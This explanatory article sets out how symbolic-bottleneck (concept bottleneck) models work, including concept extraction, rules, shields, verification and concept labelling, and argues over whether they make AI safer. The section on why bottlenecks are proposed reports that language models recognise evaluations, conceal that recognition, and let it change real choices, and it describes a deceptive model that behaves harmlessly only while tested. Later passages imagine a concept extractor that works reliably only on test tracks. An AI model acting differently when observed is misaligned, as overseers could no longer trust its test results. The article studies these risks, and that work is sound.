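# Neuro-symbolic models with a symbolic bottleneck, and the case for them as safer AI

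## What a symbolic bottleneck is

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to discrete symbols. A symbolic bottleneck is one way of combining them. A neural network reduces its input to a short list of named concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and a separate step computes the decision using only that list. Advocates propose the design for safer AI because people can inspect and correct a decision more easily when it depends on a few named concepts.

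In an ordinary neural network, almost everything between the input and the output happens in numbers that nobody has named.

### The hidden representation

A neural network is a chain of layers. Take one that receives a dashcam image and outputs "stop" or "go". The image enters as a long list of pixel values. The first layer multiplies these by its weights (numbers adjusted during training), adds up the products in many combinations, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The resulting list goes into the next layer, and so on until the last layer outputs the decision. The lists in between are the network's hidden representation of the image, and each entry is the activation of one neuron. Developers choose the training procedure but not what the entries stand for. Training produces whatever numbers help the network get "stop" and "go" right.

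The network might still have a neuron for red lights, and early interpretability researchers looked for such neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, gives a reasonable test. A neuron stands for "blue" if its activation is high when the word "blue" occurs and near zero otherwise, and if changing the activation by hand pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons fail this test because they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

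The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions to put them in. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set it out with a simple model. Write the hidden representation as

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where each f is the value of one property (how strongly "red light" is present, say) and each w is the direction in which the network stores it. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. If there are more properties than that, some directions overlap, and anyone who reads off one property also picks up bits of the others.

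In the smallest case, two properties share one neuron, which outputs +1 for a red light and −1 for a pedestrian. A later layer can recover both from the sign. A scene with both gives 0, the same as an empty road, but if the two seldom occur together, sharing the neuron reduces average accuracy only slightly. Shi and colleagues show that in general, as two properties sharing one dimension get rarer, a decoder that can zero out negative values recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder (one that only scales and shifts the value) leaves at least half of each property's variance unexplained. So the rest of the network can use information that a simple readout recovers poorly.

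Real networks are much bigger than this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes superposition as a layer of n dimensions representing many more than n features. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can be polysemantic even when a network's directions are at right angles to each other, if those directions don't line up with the neurons. Some of what a network represents may also have no human name, a possibility that Barez and colleagues include in their definition of a concept.

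### What a symbol adds

A symbol is a discrete, named unit that rules can combine with other symbols. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gives a stricter definition, listing eight conditions for a symbol system. Roughly, the symbols are arbitrary tokens, explicit rules combine them into longer strings based only on their shape, and people can give the whole system and all its parts a consistent meaning.

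Many symbols can get their meaning from combinations of other symbols. In Harnad's example, "zebra" is defined as "horse" and "stripes". Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and knows this definition, could pick out a zebra without ever having seen one.

It also matters that the rules are explicit. A thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but Harnad notes that nothing inside it represents that rule. The dashcam network likewise stops at red lights if training went well, but it has no component that an engineer could identify as the rule, let alone edit.

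Discreteness brings a more practical benefit. *Probing the Latent World* (2026), which describes a method for turning a video model's internal vectors into discrete symbols, points out that when two clips get the same symbol, you have a testable hypothesis that they are alike in some respect. Two long vectors of decimals that are close together don't give you that without additional methods. The sequence of symbols is also a complete record of what passed through the bottleneck. In the symbolic systems that *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) contrasts with neural networks, people fix the vocabulary in advance, so they know what the units mean from the start.

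Ordinary networks may also contain symbolic structure. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, for each of a variety of networks, a single equation built from explicit symbolic structure could replace the whole process that produced the network's representations, with little or no change in its behaviour. But researchers had to look for that structure after training. With a symbolic bottleneck, developers choose the concepts first and build the model so that it has to use them.

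### From image to decision

The resulting pipeline has four stages:

input → hidden representation → concepts → decision

In this design, a concept is a property that people can recognise and name, paired with a variable inside the model. The concept extractor, a neural network with ordinary hidden layers, turns the input into concept values. The reasoning layer computes the decision from those values. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the extractor as a function g and the reasoning layer as a function f, so the model's output for an input x is f(g(x)). Because x appears only inside g, two images that produce the same concept values get the same decision, however different they look.

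*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the stages with a driving example. It simplifies BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images, to a few yes-or-no concepts. The rule is to stop if "red light" or "pedestrian" is present. For one image, the concept extractor outputs a probability of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian".

The car may go only if both are absent. If the two concepts are independent, the probability of that is the product of the two separate probabilities of absence, so

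P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92

Anyone can follow this and see what the decision depends on. With "red light" at 0, the sum is 0.2, so the red light accounts for nearly all of the original total.

This calculation assumes independence only to make the arithmetic easy, but without that assumption the two inputs don't determine the chance of "stop". If a pedestrian could be there only when the light was red, the chance would be 0.9. If there were always a red light, a pedestrian or both, it would be 1. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that symbolic concepts must be independent among the field's misconceptions, since other models let concepts depend on each other directly.

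The calculation also doesn't show where the 0.9 came from. An explanation in terms of concepts is faithful to the symbolic part of the model, as Marra and colleagues put it, but doesn't cover how the neural part produced its symbols. Nothing in the arithmetic forces the variable named "red light" to respond to red lights, so a model can get every training decision right with the names attached to the wrong things.

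Some researchers would not call all of these models symbolic. Harnad dismissed a set of names that are never combined as "just an inert taxonomy", and a model that feeds its concepts into a learned weighted sum, with no rules, arguably has only that. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet similarly count a method as neurosymbolic only if it contains explicit symbols with defined operations and those operations take part in training or running the model. Marra and colleagues compare the two kinds of model more freely, describing the symbols in rule-based models as an interpretable bottleneck similar to the one in Koh and colleagues' models. The broader usage seems more helpful for discussing safety, because in both kinds of model the decision is supposed to go through the named concepts.

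### Probes, penalties and outside solvers

Several other techniques also involve named concepts or explicit rules, and it is easy to take them for a symbolic bottleneck.

Probes and sparse autoencoders are tools for interpreting a trained model. A probe is a small classifier that takes the hidden representation and predicts whether some concept is present. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden representation as a sum of a few of them, and people or other models then try to describe each direction in words. Either tool could attach the label "red light" to something inside the dashcam network. But the network doesn't use that label to compute its decision, so removing the probe wouldn't change how the car drives. A bottleneck model does compute its decision from its concept layer, and can't produce one without it.

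Probes can also be less accurate than bottleneck models at identifying the concepts. Koh and colleagues trained bottleneck models to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and compared them with linear probes on a standard network trained only to predict species. The probes got the attributes wrong 9% of the time, against 3% for the bottleneck models. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were clinical signs of arthritis, the typical error was 0.68 for the best probe and 0.53 for the bottleneck models. These were linear probes on 2020-era image networks, so the gap may be larger or smaller in other models.

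A network can contain information that it never uses, so even a more accurate probe wouldn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. High scores on standard evaluations of sparse autoencoders don't show this either. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the activations along a direction and observing the effect on the output. This works in some cases. For example, Barez and colleagues discuss a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, though they add that the model may also represent refusal in places that this direction doesn't capture.

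Training penalties use a rule only while the model is learning. The best-known example is the Semantic Loss, a method from 2018. In the version that Marconato and colleagues describe, one network outputs both the concepts and the decision, side by side. During training, a penalty pushes the network towards concept combinations that fit the correct decision under the rule. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the network assigns to those combinations. For the earlier image with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, if the correct label is "stop", the fitting combinations have a total probability of 0.92, and the penalty is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. If the label is "go", only "no red light, no pedestrian" fits, with probability 0.08, and the penalty is about 2.5.

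But the penalty applies only during training. When the car is on the road, the network outputs its decision directly, and nothing prevents it from giving "red light" a probability of 0.9 and choosing "go". According to Marconato and colleagues, training can exclude such contradictions only by reducing the penalty to exactly zero, and even then they might occur on new inputs. A model with the rule in its reasoning layer gives probability zero to any decision that contradicts its concepts.

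However, a penalty takes less memory at run time, since the symbolic machinery can be removed after training. Marconato and colleagues also note that both methods, if trained to the optimum, lead to concept extractors that comply with the rule. The methods differ when training falls short of the optimum or the input is unusual, and those are the cases a safety engineer would worry about most.

A neural model that calls an outside solver or proof checker can also be mistaken for one with a symbolic bottleneck. Marra and colleagues cite AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, and language-model agents that submit their proofs to the checker Lean. These systems are neuro-symbolic by most definitions, and the checker provides a very strong guarantee, but only about the finished proof. The network picks each step of the proof from its ordinary hidden representation, without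 passing through a list of named concepts.

Systems that combine a language model with a solver can be harder to classify. Suppose a language model turns a description of a road scene into logical facts, and a solver applies the traffic rules to those facts. If the solver's answer is final, the system has a symbolic bottleneck, and the language model is its concept extractor. If the language model instead reads the solver's answer and makes the final decision with access to the original description, the system doesn't have a symbolic bottleneck. Mättas and colleagues treat a plain tool call as adjacent context rather than neurosymbolic evidence, unless the model produces something formal that explicit operations then execute or check.

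### Origins

The underlying concern is older than deep learning. Harnad's paper compared a purely symbolic program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed a hybrid in which neural networks learn to connect elementary names to the things they refer to, and longer symbol strings inherit their meaning from those names. Harnad was writing about models of the mind, and he wanted symbols whose meaning didn't depend on an interpreter. Builders of a symbolic bottleneck only need a variable such as "red light" to go up when there is a red light.

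By 2009, computer-vision researchers were using predicted attributes to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end networks, which are trained to go straight from input to answer, soon became more accurate. Two lines of research then revived the idea.

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) started from an existing programming language for probabilistic logic rules and let a neural network supply the probabilities of some facts. In the main demonstration, the system was trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The program contained the rule for addition, and the training signal passed back through that rule, so the network learned to recognise individual digits without labels for them. With a small change to the program, the system could then add three-digit numbers after training only on single-digit addition, at somewhat lower accuracy because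 the errors compounded. The ordinary neural network used for comparison could not do this.

Two years later, Koh and colleagues, who worked in image recognition, made roughly the opposite choice. Their models had no rules. People labelled the concepts in every training example, and a small learned function computed the answer from the concepts. They could adapt almost any existing network by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a training term that pulls each neuron's output towards its label.

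## Why a symbolic bottleneck is proposed for safer AI

Developers mostly judge whether an AI system is safe by watching what it does. They run it on test cases, hire people to provoke it into misbehaving, and fix the problems they find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that such tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out. If a driverless car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, engineers can put a rough limit on how often it fails on similar roads. But that limit may no longer hold if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars.

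Tests are even less informative when a model can recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites UK government tests in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

Newer models seem to act on this recognition more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 that used readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the readings suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema notes that Anthropic said little about which way those choices changed, or by how much. The figures make good test results harder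 to interpret, though they don't show that either model behaves worse outside tests. In the worst case that Apollo Research (2026) describes, a model that can deceive and recognise tests appears harmless during testing and behaves differently once people are using it.

Developers also monitor models in use, typically by having a second model read the first one's actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

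A symbolic bottleneck would let people check the symbols a model decides from, as well as its behaviour. The dashcam model decides only from "red light" and "pedestrian", so any sign that it is being tested can affect the car only by changing one of those values.

### The promised benefits

The most basic benefit is that people can inspect the reasons for a decision. Marra and colleagues write that people can trace which symbols led to a prediction and how, as long as the reasoning isn't too complex and the symbols have the same meaning in the model as they do for its users. Their paper came out of a workshop that CNRS, France's national research organisation, held in October 2026.

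In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Xiaocong Yang adds that people can inspect concept values before the model makes its decision. Most interpretability tools reconstruct a computation after the model has finished it, which is too late if the output is an irreversible action. In Yang's example, a customer-service model calculates a refund at a named checkpoint, where someone can check the amount and change it before the money goes out.

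A symbolic bottleneck also lets people change a value. If the dashcam model mistakes a red shop sign for a traffic light, an engineer can set "red light" to 0 and recompute the decision. Marra and colleagues suggest that developers could also use such corrections to retrain the model, so it doesn't repeat the mistake on similar images.

Logic can also help people correct a network that has no bottleneck. In *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2024), the researchers trained probes on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, for concepts such as "stripes" and "horse family", using 150 example images of each. They then tested the statement "anything striped and in the horse family is a zebra" on 3,000 images and found a truth value of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. As expected, the network classed a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, as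 a zebra.

The researchers then added a rule that a striped member of the horse family is not a zebra unless it is black and white. They retrained the network for five iterations, and the rule's truth value rose from 0.09 to 0.94. The score for "zebra" on the quagga picture fell to 0.08, while the network still recognised the stripes and the horse family. This result is encouraging, but the rule only acted during training, like the Semantic Loss. With a symbolic bottleneck, an engineer could put the rule in the reasoning layer, and every decision would go through it.

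Enforcement is probably the benefit that matters most for safety. Rewards and training penalties only encourage a model to follow a rule. Marra and colleagues point out that an explicit decision layer can reject or repair an output that breaks it. When such a layer checks an agent's proposed actions, it is called a shield. For example, a car's shield might block "go" whenever the probability of "pedestrian" is above 0.1.

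Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious form of enforcement. A world model predicts what an output would do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the output meets the specification or bounds the probability of a violation. The system may act only if the verifier approves. This approach doesn't depend on a symbolic bottleneck inside the AI that proposes the action, which can remain completely opaque.

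The specification contains the named concepts. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (none at all) to level 7 (everything people might want). At level 4, people write the specification in logic but use neural networks to connect some of its concepts to physical reality. This is in effect a concept extractor with rules applied to its output, except that it checks decisions rather than making them.

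The remaining benefit is that engineers could verify the parts separately and reuse them. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Artur d'Avila Garcez, a long-standing advocate of the field, writes that the field should achieve safety through verifiable descriptions of a network's modules. His example of reuse is a rule that a system could learn from towers of blocks: if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. In symbolic form, the rule also works for comparing numbers and for any quantity of objects. A carmaker could keep its verified traffic rules when it changed cameras and retest only the concept extractor. However, Marra and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine when guarantees about individual components extend to the complete system.

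Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, take verification much further. They want AI to discover useful algorithms and then write them as ordinary code, with a formal proof that the code meets its specification. Hardware would run only code that has such a proof. They expect the deployed code will generally not be a neural network, because language models look too messy inside to verify. Their paper is often relevant to arguments for symbolic AI, but it supports replacing the network rather than adding a layer of concepts to it.

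DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on combining learning with symbols through its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme (ANSR). In its call for proposals, DARPA (2022) argued that learned systems lack transparency and robustness, while symbolic systems can offer assurance but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. The agency announced the research teams in *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023). On the programme page, it defines a trustworthy system partly by its robustness to adversarial changes and partly by a framework for gathering and analysing evidence about safety. As of July 2025, Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) listed ANSR within DARPA's research on "human-machine symbiosis". According to Yang, interpretability is one of three AI research priorities for AI Forge, a newer programme that DARPA runs with other US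 agencies. DARPA is therefore still pursuing interpretability in 2026, though AI Forge covers interpretable AI generally rather than only neuro-symbolic systems.

### What the argument assumes

These benefits depend on each concept matching its name. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving model that learns to represent pedestrians as red lights. Suppose someone is crossing at a green light and this model outputs 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". The usual rule is to stop for either, so the car stops with probability 0.92 and nobody notices a problem. Then a manufacturer puts the same concept extractor in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians. The ambulance's rule depends only on "pedestrian", so it stops with probability 0.2. The reasoning layer worked correctly, but reusing the extractor made its error dangerous.

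Occasional mistakes matter too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe under that model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The same reasoning applies to a concept extractor. If it errs at most once in a thousand decisions, a proof that assumes correct concepts guarantees only about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of 1,000 safe decisions in a row. The real chance could be much higher, since many mistakes do no harm, but the proof doesn't establish that.

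The decision must also depend only on the concepts. Suppose engineers feed an extra, unnamed input into the dashcam model's reasoning layer to improve accuracy. That input might carry useful information, such as brake lights ahead, but it might also encode whether the car is on a test track. The car could then behave differently in tests even when both concepts had the same values, and someone who set "red light" to 0 would no longer know what the car would do.

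Extra information can also pass through the named concepts. If the extractor outputs 0.20 for "pedestrian" on public roads and 0.21 on test tracks, a learned reasoning layer could detect the difference. With the fixed formula, the probability of stopping would only rise from 0.920 to 0.921.

The vocabulary has to cover whatever matters for safety. Suppose a car's only concepts are "red light" and "pedestrian", and each carries only its stated meaning. If a fallen tree blocks the road, both concepts are 0, exactly as on a clear road, so the car drives into the tree. Engineers can add "obstacle" to the list, but only if they think of it. This may be manageable for one narrow task. For a general-purpose language model, Yang considers it intractable for experts to build a complete symbolic system by hand, and cites Cyc, a project that began trying to write down general knowledge in the 1980s.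 Gaps in the vocabulary also make it more tempting to add an unnamed extra input, which is an easy way to recover the missing information.

The rules also have to express what people want. A car that followed the rule "stop if a pedestrian is present" would hardly ever move in a busy city, because its camera would keep seeing people on the pavement. Marra and colleagues warn that a model can provably satisfy its formal specification and still not do what its users intended. For driving, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rulebook that sets priorities among the rules, plus a smaller set of core safety rules for unfamiliar situations. Someone still has to choose the priorities, but regulators and the public could see and dispute them.

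Broader rules are much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead measure something simpler that usually accompanies harm, but it may stop being a reliable sign of harm once a capable system optimises for it.

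Finally, the bottleneck must not reduce capability too much. If the car with the bottleneck brakes for no reason once an hour and the ordinary one doesn't, manufacturers will probably sell the ordinary one, and the safer design won't protect anybody. Dalrymple and colleagues call such losses a "safety tax". They hope developers could spread the tax over many systems, since a good specification and verification method would make each new system easier to check.

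### Computation before the concepts

A concept layer shows how the model used "pedestrian", but not how the extractor network arrived at it. That network can be very large, and people might object to some of what it computes. For example, it could detect a test track and report pedestrians reliably there but unreliably elsewhere, and the reasoning layer would look fine in both places.

This couldn't happen if "pedestrian" always meant that there was a pedestrian. The obvious way to check that is to show the extractor many images and compare its answers with the truth. But that is a behavioural test, and it has the same weakness that made the bottleneck attractive, which is that a model may recognise a test and adjust its answers on purpose. This seems a minor concern for a small image network, which is unlikely to do so, but a more serious one if the extractor is itself a language model like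 the ones in the AISI and Anthropic tests.

The safety benefit depends on which concepts the bottleneck uses. Anyone can check whether the label "pedestrian" is correct by looking at the road. But if the concept is "this plan is safe", nearly all the reasoning happens inside the extractor, and the next layer just passes on its answer.

One reply is that the bottleneck at least limits what hidden computation can do. If both dashcam concepts are yes or no, the extractor has only four possible outputs, however sophisticated its internal processing, so it can't pass a detailed plan through in a single step. However, one wrong "no pedestrian" is still enough to cause an accident.

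Yang proposes several checkpoints instead of one, because a single bottleneck shows a computation with many steps at only one point. If the refund is wrong, staff could then see at which checkpoint the error first appeared. The network would still be opaque between checkpoints, but each opaque stretch would be shorter.

Marra and colleagues suggest studying the neural part with other interpretability methods, such as identifying the circuits that produce a symbol. Yang is less optimistic about those methods, arguing that they are far better at explaining what a model represents than at changing what it does. But with a symbolic bottleneck, researchers could look for what produces a particular symbol, such as "pedestrian", rather than try to explain the whole network's behaviour.

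Replacing the extractor with verified code, as Tegmark and Omohundro would prefer, would require a formal definition of what counts as a pedestrian in an image. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that formally defining correct object detection may not be possible. They recommend specifying safety for the whole vehicle, for instance that it must not hit anyone, and deriving from that what each component has to guarantee. This avoids defining "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but the safety proof would still need an assumption about how often the detector is wrong.

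### Competing with ordinary models

Some AI safety researchers doubt that neuro-symbolic systems can compete with ordinary neural networks. If they can't, the most capable and potentially most dangerous systems will be built some other way, however good the safety argument is. Advocates concede much of this. In December 2025, d'Avila Garcez wrote that AI industry leaders had not adopted neurosymbolic AI as a mainstream approach. Yang observes that most existing neuro-symbolic models have a small neural component and work in only one domain. Marra and colleagues think academics would struggle to compete directly with companies because of the data and computing power required.

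Separating concepts cleanly also has a likely technical drawback, which is losing the advantage of superposition. Yang points out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions a d-dimensional space can hold grows exponentially with d. If every direction had to stand for one separate concept, the number would grow only in proportion to d.

Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless expect no loss of performance from their approach. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they are good at learning, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, conventional software can run it just as efficiently. This seems plausible for algorithms that people can extract, but extracting them is the hard part. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, by which point it might be too late. As an alternative,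 they propose having a second AI study the first one's network.

The proof-writing half of their plan looks much more realistic than it did in 2023, since systems such as AlphaProof can find formal proofs of difficult mathematics. The extraction half has progressed less. d'Avila Garcez calls it the main bottleneck to scaling up his approach, and describes extracting knowledge from large language models as "a daunting task, if not impossible". He recommends extracting rules from small parts of a network during training, reasoning about them, and feeding the results back in. He also argues that simply scaling up language models has failed, but those models have improved so much since then that this is a weak reason for optimism about the alternative.

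Yang would keep most of the network unconstrained and require readable concepts only at a few checkpoints. This should preserve more of the network's capability, but it makes the objection about hidden computation harder to answer, because more of the computation happens where nobody can read it. Adding checkpoints would make more of the computation readable but would leave the network less free to use the representations that make it capable.

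Symbolic structure might also save resources. Marra and colleagues hypothesize that models need less data and fewer parameters if they don't have to learn rules that people already know. This would help most where budgets are small, and might not help frontier models.

Regulation could change the incentives. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to drug approval, where a company has to demonstrate that a product is safe before selling it. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want developers to carry the burden of proof above certain levels of risk. Under such rules, a carmaker might accept a braking system that performs somewhat worse if it could justify the system's decisions to a regulator. Engineers also have a reasonable chance of listing the concepts relevant to braking, but it is much harder to see what that list would be for a general-purpose assistant.

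## Choosing the concepts and building the layer

A symbolic bottleneck needs a vocabulary, which is a list of concepts and their meanings, and a model that can detect each concept in its input. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 concept bottleneck models, treats vocabulary and detection as separate design choices because developers can make them in either order. They can choose the concepts first and train a network to detect them, or let a network find recurring patterns and name the patterns afterwards.

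Choosing the concepts first matters for safety. A rule about pedestrians needs a concept for pedestrians, and the only way to be sure the list has one is to include it from the start.

### Labels from people

The most direct method is to have people label every training example. The standard test set is CUB, the 11,788 bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, one per photo, checked for 312 attributes such as beak shape, making about 3.7 million judgements in total. For the knee X-rays, radiologists graded 10 clinical signs for each of 36,369 data points, and a radiologist's time costs far more than an online worker's. If the developers later want to add a concept, someone has to go through all the images again.

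The bird labels contained many mistakes, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote. If workers had marked more than half of the crow photos as showing black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". The researchers also dropped attributes that few species had, which left 112.

The vote removes random mistakes, but it also removes real differences between photos. A bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch still gets a label for leg colour. If most photos of a species show males, the females get the males' colours. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the cleaned labels with the original ones for each photo and found that they agreed only about 82% of the time. Agreement rose to just 84% for the labels that workers were most certain about, so careless workers are probably not the main reason for the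 disagreement.

The usual measure of concept accuracy is hard to trust on CUB because every bird of a species has the same labels. A model could score 100% by recognising the species and looking up its attributes, without checking the beak or legs. The knee X-rays don't have this problem, since each has its own labels.

### Labels from other models

Label-free concept bottleneck models use other AI models instead of human labellers. A language model suggests the concepts, for example by listing visual features that help to identify a chainsaw. A vision-language model then estimates how strongly each concept applies to each image.

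Many of these systems use CLIP, a model that turns both images and text into vectors and gives similar vectors to pictures and captions that belong together. For an image x and a concept description t, the score is

s(x, t) = cos(I(x), T(t))

where I and T are CLIP's image and text encoders and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score is close to 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Some systems train a separate concept extractor to reproduce these scores. Others keep CLIP in the finished model and send its scores straight to the reasoning layer.

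*Language in a Bottle* (2022) reports that GPT-3 wrote 500 candidate concepts for one category in about five minutes, at a cost of about $0.20, so concepts for all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, would cost about $200. To add a concept, the developer only has to write a new description.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) acknowledges two limitations of this approach. The language model may leave out an important concept, and the method works best on the kinds of image that CLIP handles well. For specialised data that already has human labels, such as medical images, the paper recommends using those labels.

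Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured how good the machine-made labels are. They tested CLIP, along with Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects that match a description, and a small version of LLaVA, which answers questions about images. They gave the models lists of concepts that people had already labelled, so the models only had to decide which concepts applied to each image. They measured precision, the share of a model's "yes" labels that are correct, and recall, the share of true "yes" labels that it finds. They averaged both measures so that "no" labels also counted.

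| Labelling model | Simple 3D shapes: precision / recall | Celebrity faces: precision / recall | Birds (CUB): precision / recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The worst results were on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, even though a small child could label them. Debole and colleagues suspect that these pictures were too different from the models' training data. If so, a labelling model that does well on ordinary dashcam footage could still do badly on footage from an unusual camera, and developers would need some human labels to find out.

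The researchers also trained bottleneck models on machine-made labels, and these often got the right answer from the wrong concepts. When the task was to detect a red pill-shaped object among the simple shapes, the machine-labelled model scored 0.96 out of 1, close to the 0.99 of a model trained on human labels. But its concepts scored only 0.31, against 0.99. Guessing normally scores 0.5 on the concept measure, so it is hard to know what 0.31 means, but the gap is very large. On the faces, where the task was to predict the celebrity's recorded gender, the machine-labelled model did better than the human-labelled one (0.99 against 0.95), though its concepts were much worse (0.41 against 0.75). Such a model might classify someone as male because it detected a necktie that isn't in the picture.

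These labelling models were small even by 2025 standards, and current ones would probably do better. Debole and colleagues also expected improvement, but pointed out that larger models make labelling more expensive.

It may work better to combine the two kinds of label. In *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), experts label as little as 1% of the images, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process spreads their labels to the rest. It relies on the vision-language model only to judge which images are alike. For two images with vectors a and b, the similarity is

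K(a, b) = α² exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²)

where α and ρ are constants fitted to the data. An unlabelled image gets concept values close to those of the labelled images it most resembles. If it doesn't resemble any of them, the method reports high uncertainty, which also tells the experts which concepts to label next. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those of fully label-free models, even with labels on only 1% of the data. For a safety application this seems like a sensible use of an expert's time.

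### Concepts found inside a network

A developer who doesn't know which concepts matter can look for them in a trained network. Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to do this, and each direction in an autoencoder's dictionary is a candidate concept. But a dictionary can contain tens of thousands of directions, far more than anybody could check.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, describe a way to choose a small set. They start with a trained network whose weights they no longer change, and train a sparse autoencoder on its activations. They also train an ordinary black-box classifier, the teacher, on the same activations. Then they build the bottleneck one concept at a time:

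1. They find the examples where the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's.
2. In those examples, they find the parts of the image or text that the teacher relies on and the bottleneck doesn't.
3. They list the dictionary entries that are active in those parts.
4. They add the entry that best accounts for the remaining difference, and retrain the reasoning layer.

For the fourth step, let R be the part of the teacher's output that the current concepts can't explain, and let c be the list of one candidate's activations across all the examples. The candidate's score is ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖, which is high if the candidate tends to be active where something is still unexplained. The process stops when the bottleneck is about as accurate as the teacher or when new concepts no longer help.

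On a set of easily distinguished photographs, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which helped the model recognise chainsaws. The fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped it recognise golf balls.

The bottleneck needs far fewer concepts than the dictionary contains. It sorted news stories by topic with 90.4% accuracy using about 94 concepts, which matched a linear classifier with access to all 31,477 active dictionary entries. On sentences from medical abstracts, accuracy was 76.0% with 100 concepts and 73.6% with 25,893. Skin lesions were harder, and the bottleneck needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own full accuracy on them and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

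These concepts still need names. For images, Stammer and colleagues use an AI agent that generates or edits pictures to test, for example, whether a concept responds to an object's colour or its shape. For text, they had one language model describe each concept from the documents that activated it most. A second model used only that description to predict how strongly other documents would activate the concept. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.47 for the news stories and 0.53 for the medical sentences, so the descriptions capture only part of what the concepts respond to. The researchers recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

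A bottleneck built this way also inherits the teacher's faults. If the teacher recognises wolves by the snow behind them, the procedure will select a concept for snow. This might be useful, because someone could notice "snow" on a short list of concepts. The method can only select concepts that are in the dictionary, which is a bigger problem for rule-writers. If no direction corresponds to pedestrians, they can't write the pedestrian rule.

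### Training the layer in or extracting it

Koh and colleagues put the concept layer into the network and trained it there. Most of the later methods in this section start from a trained network instead, and *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes this as a trend. Starting from a trained network saves computing power, since the developers may only need to train the last layer. It also lets them use a network that someone else trained on far more data than they have.

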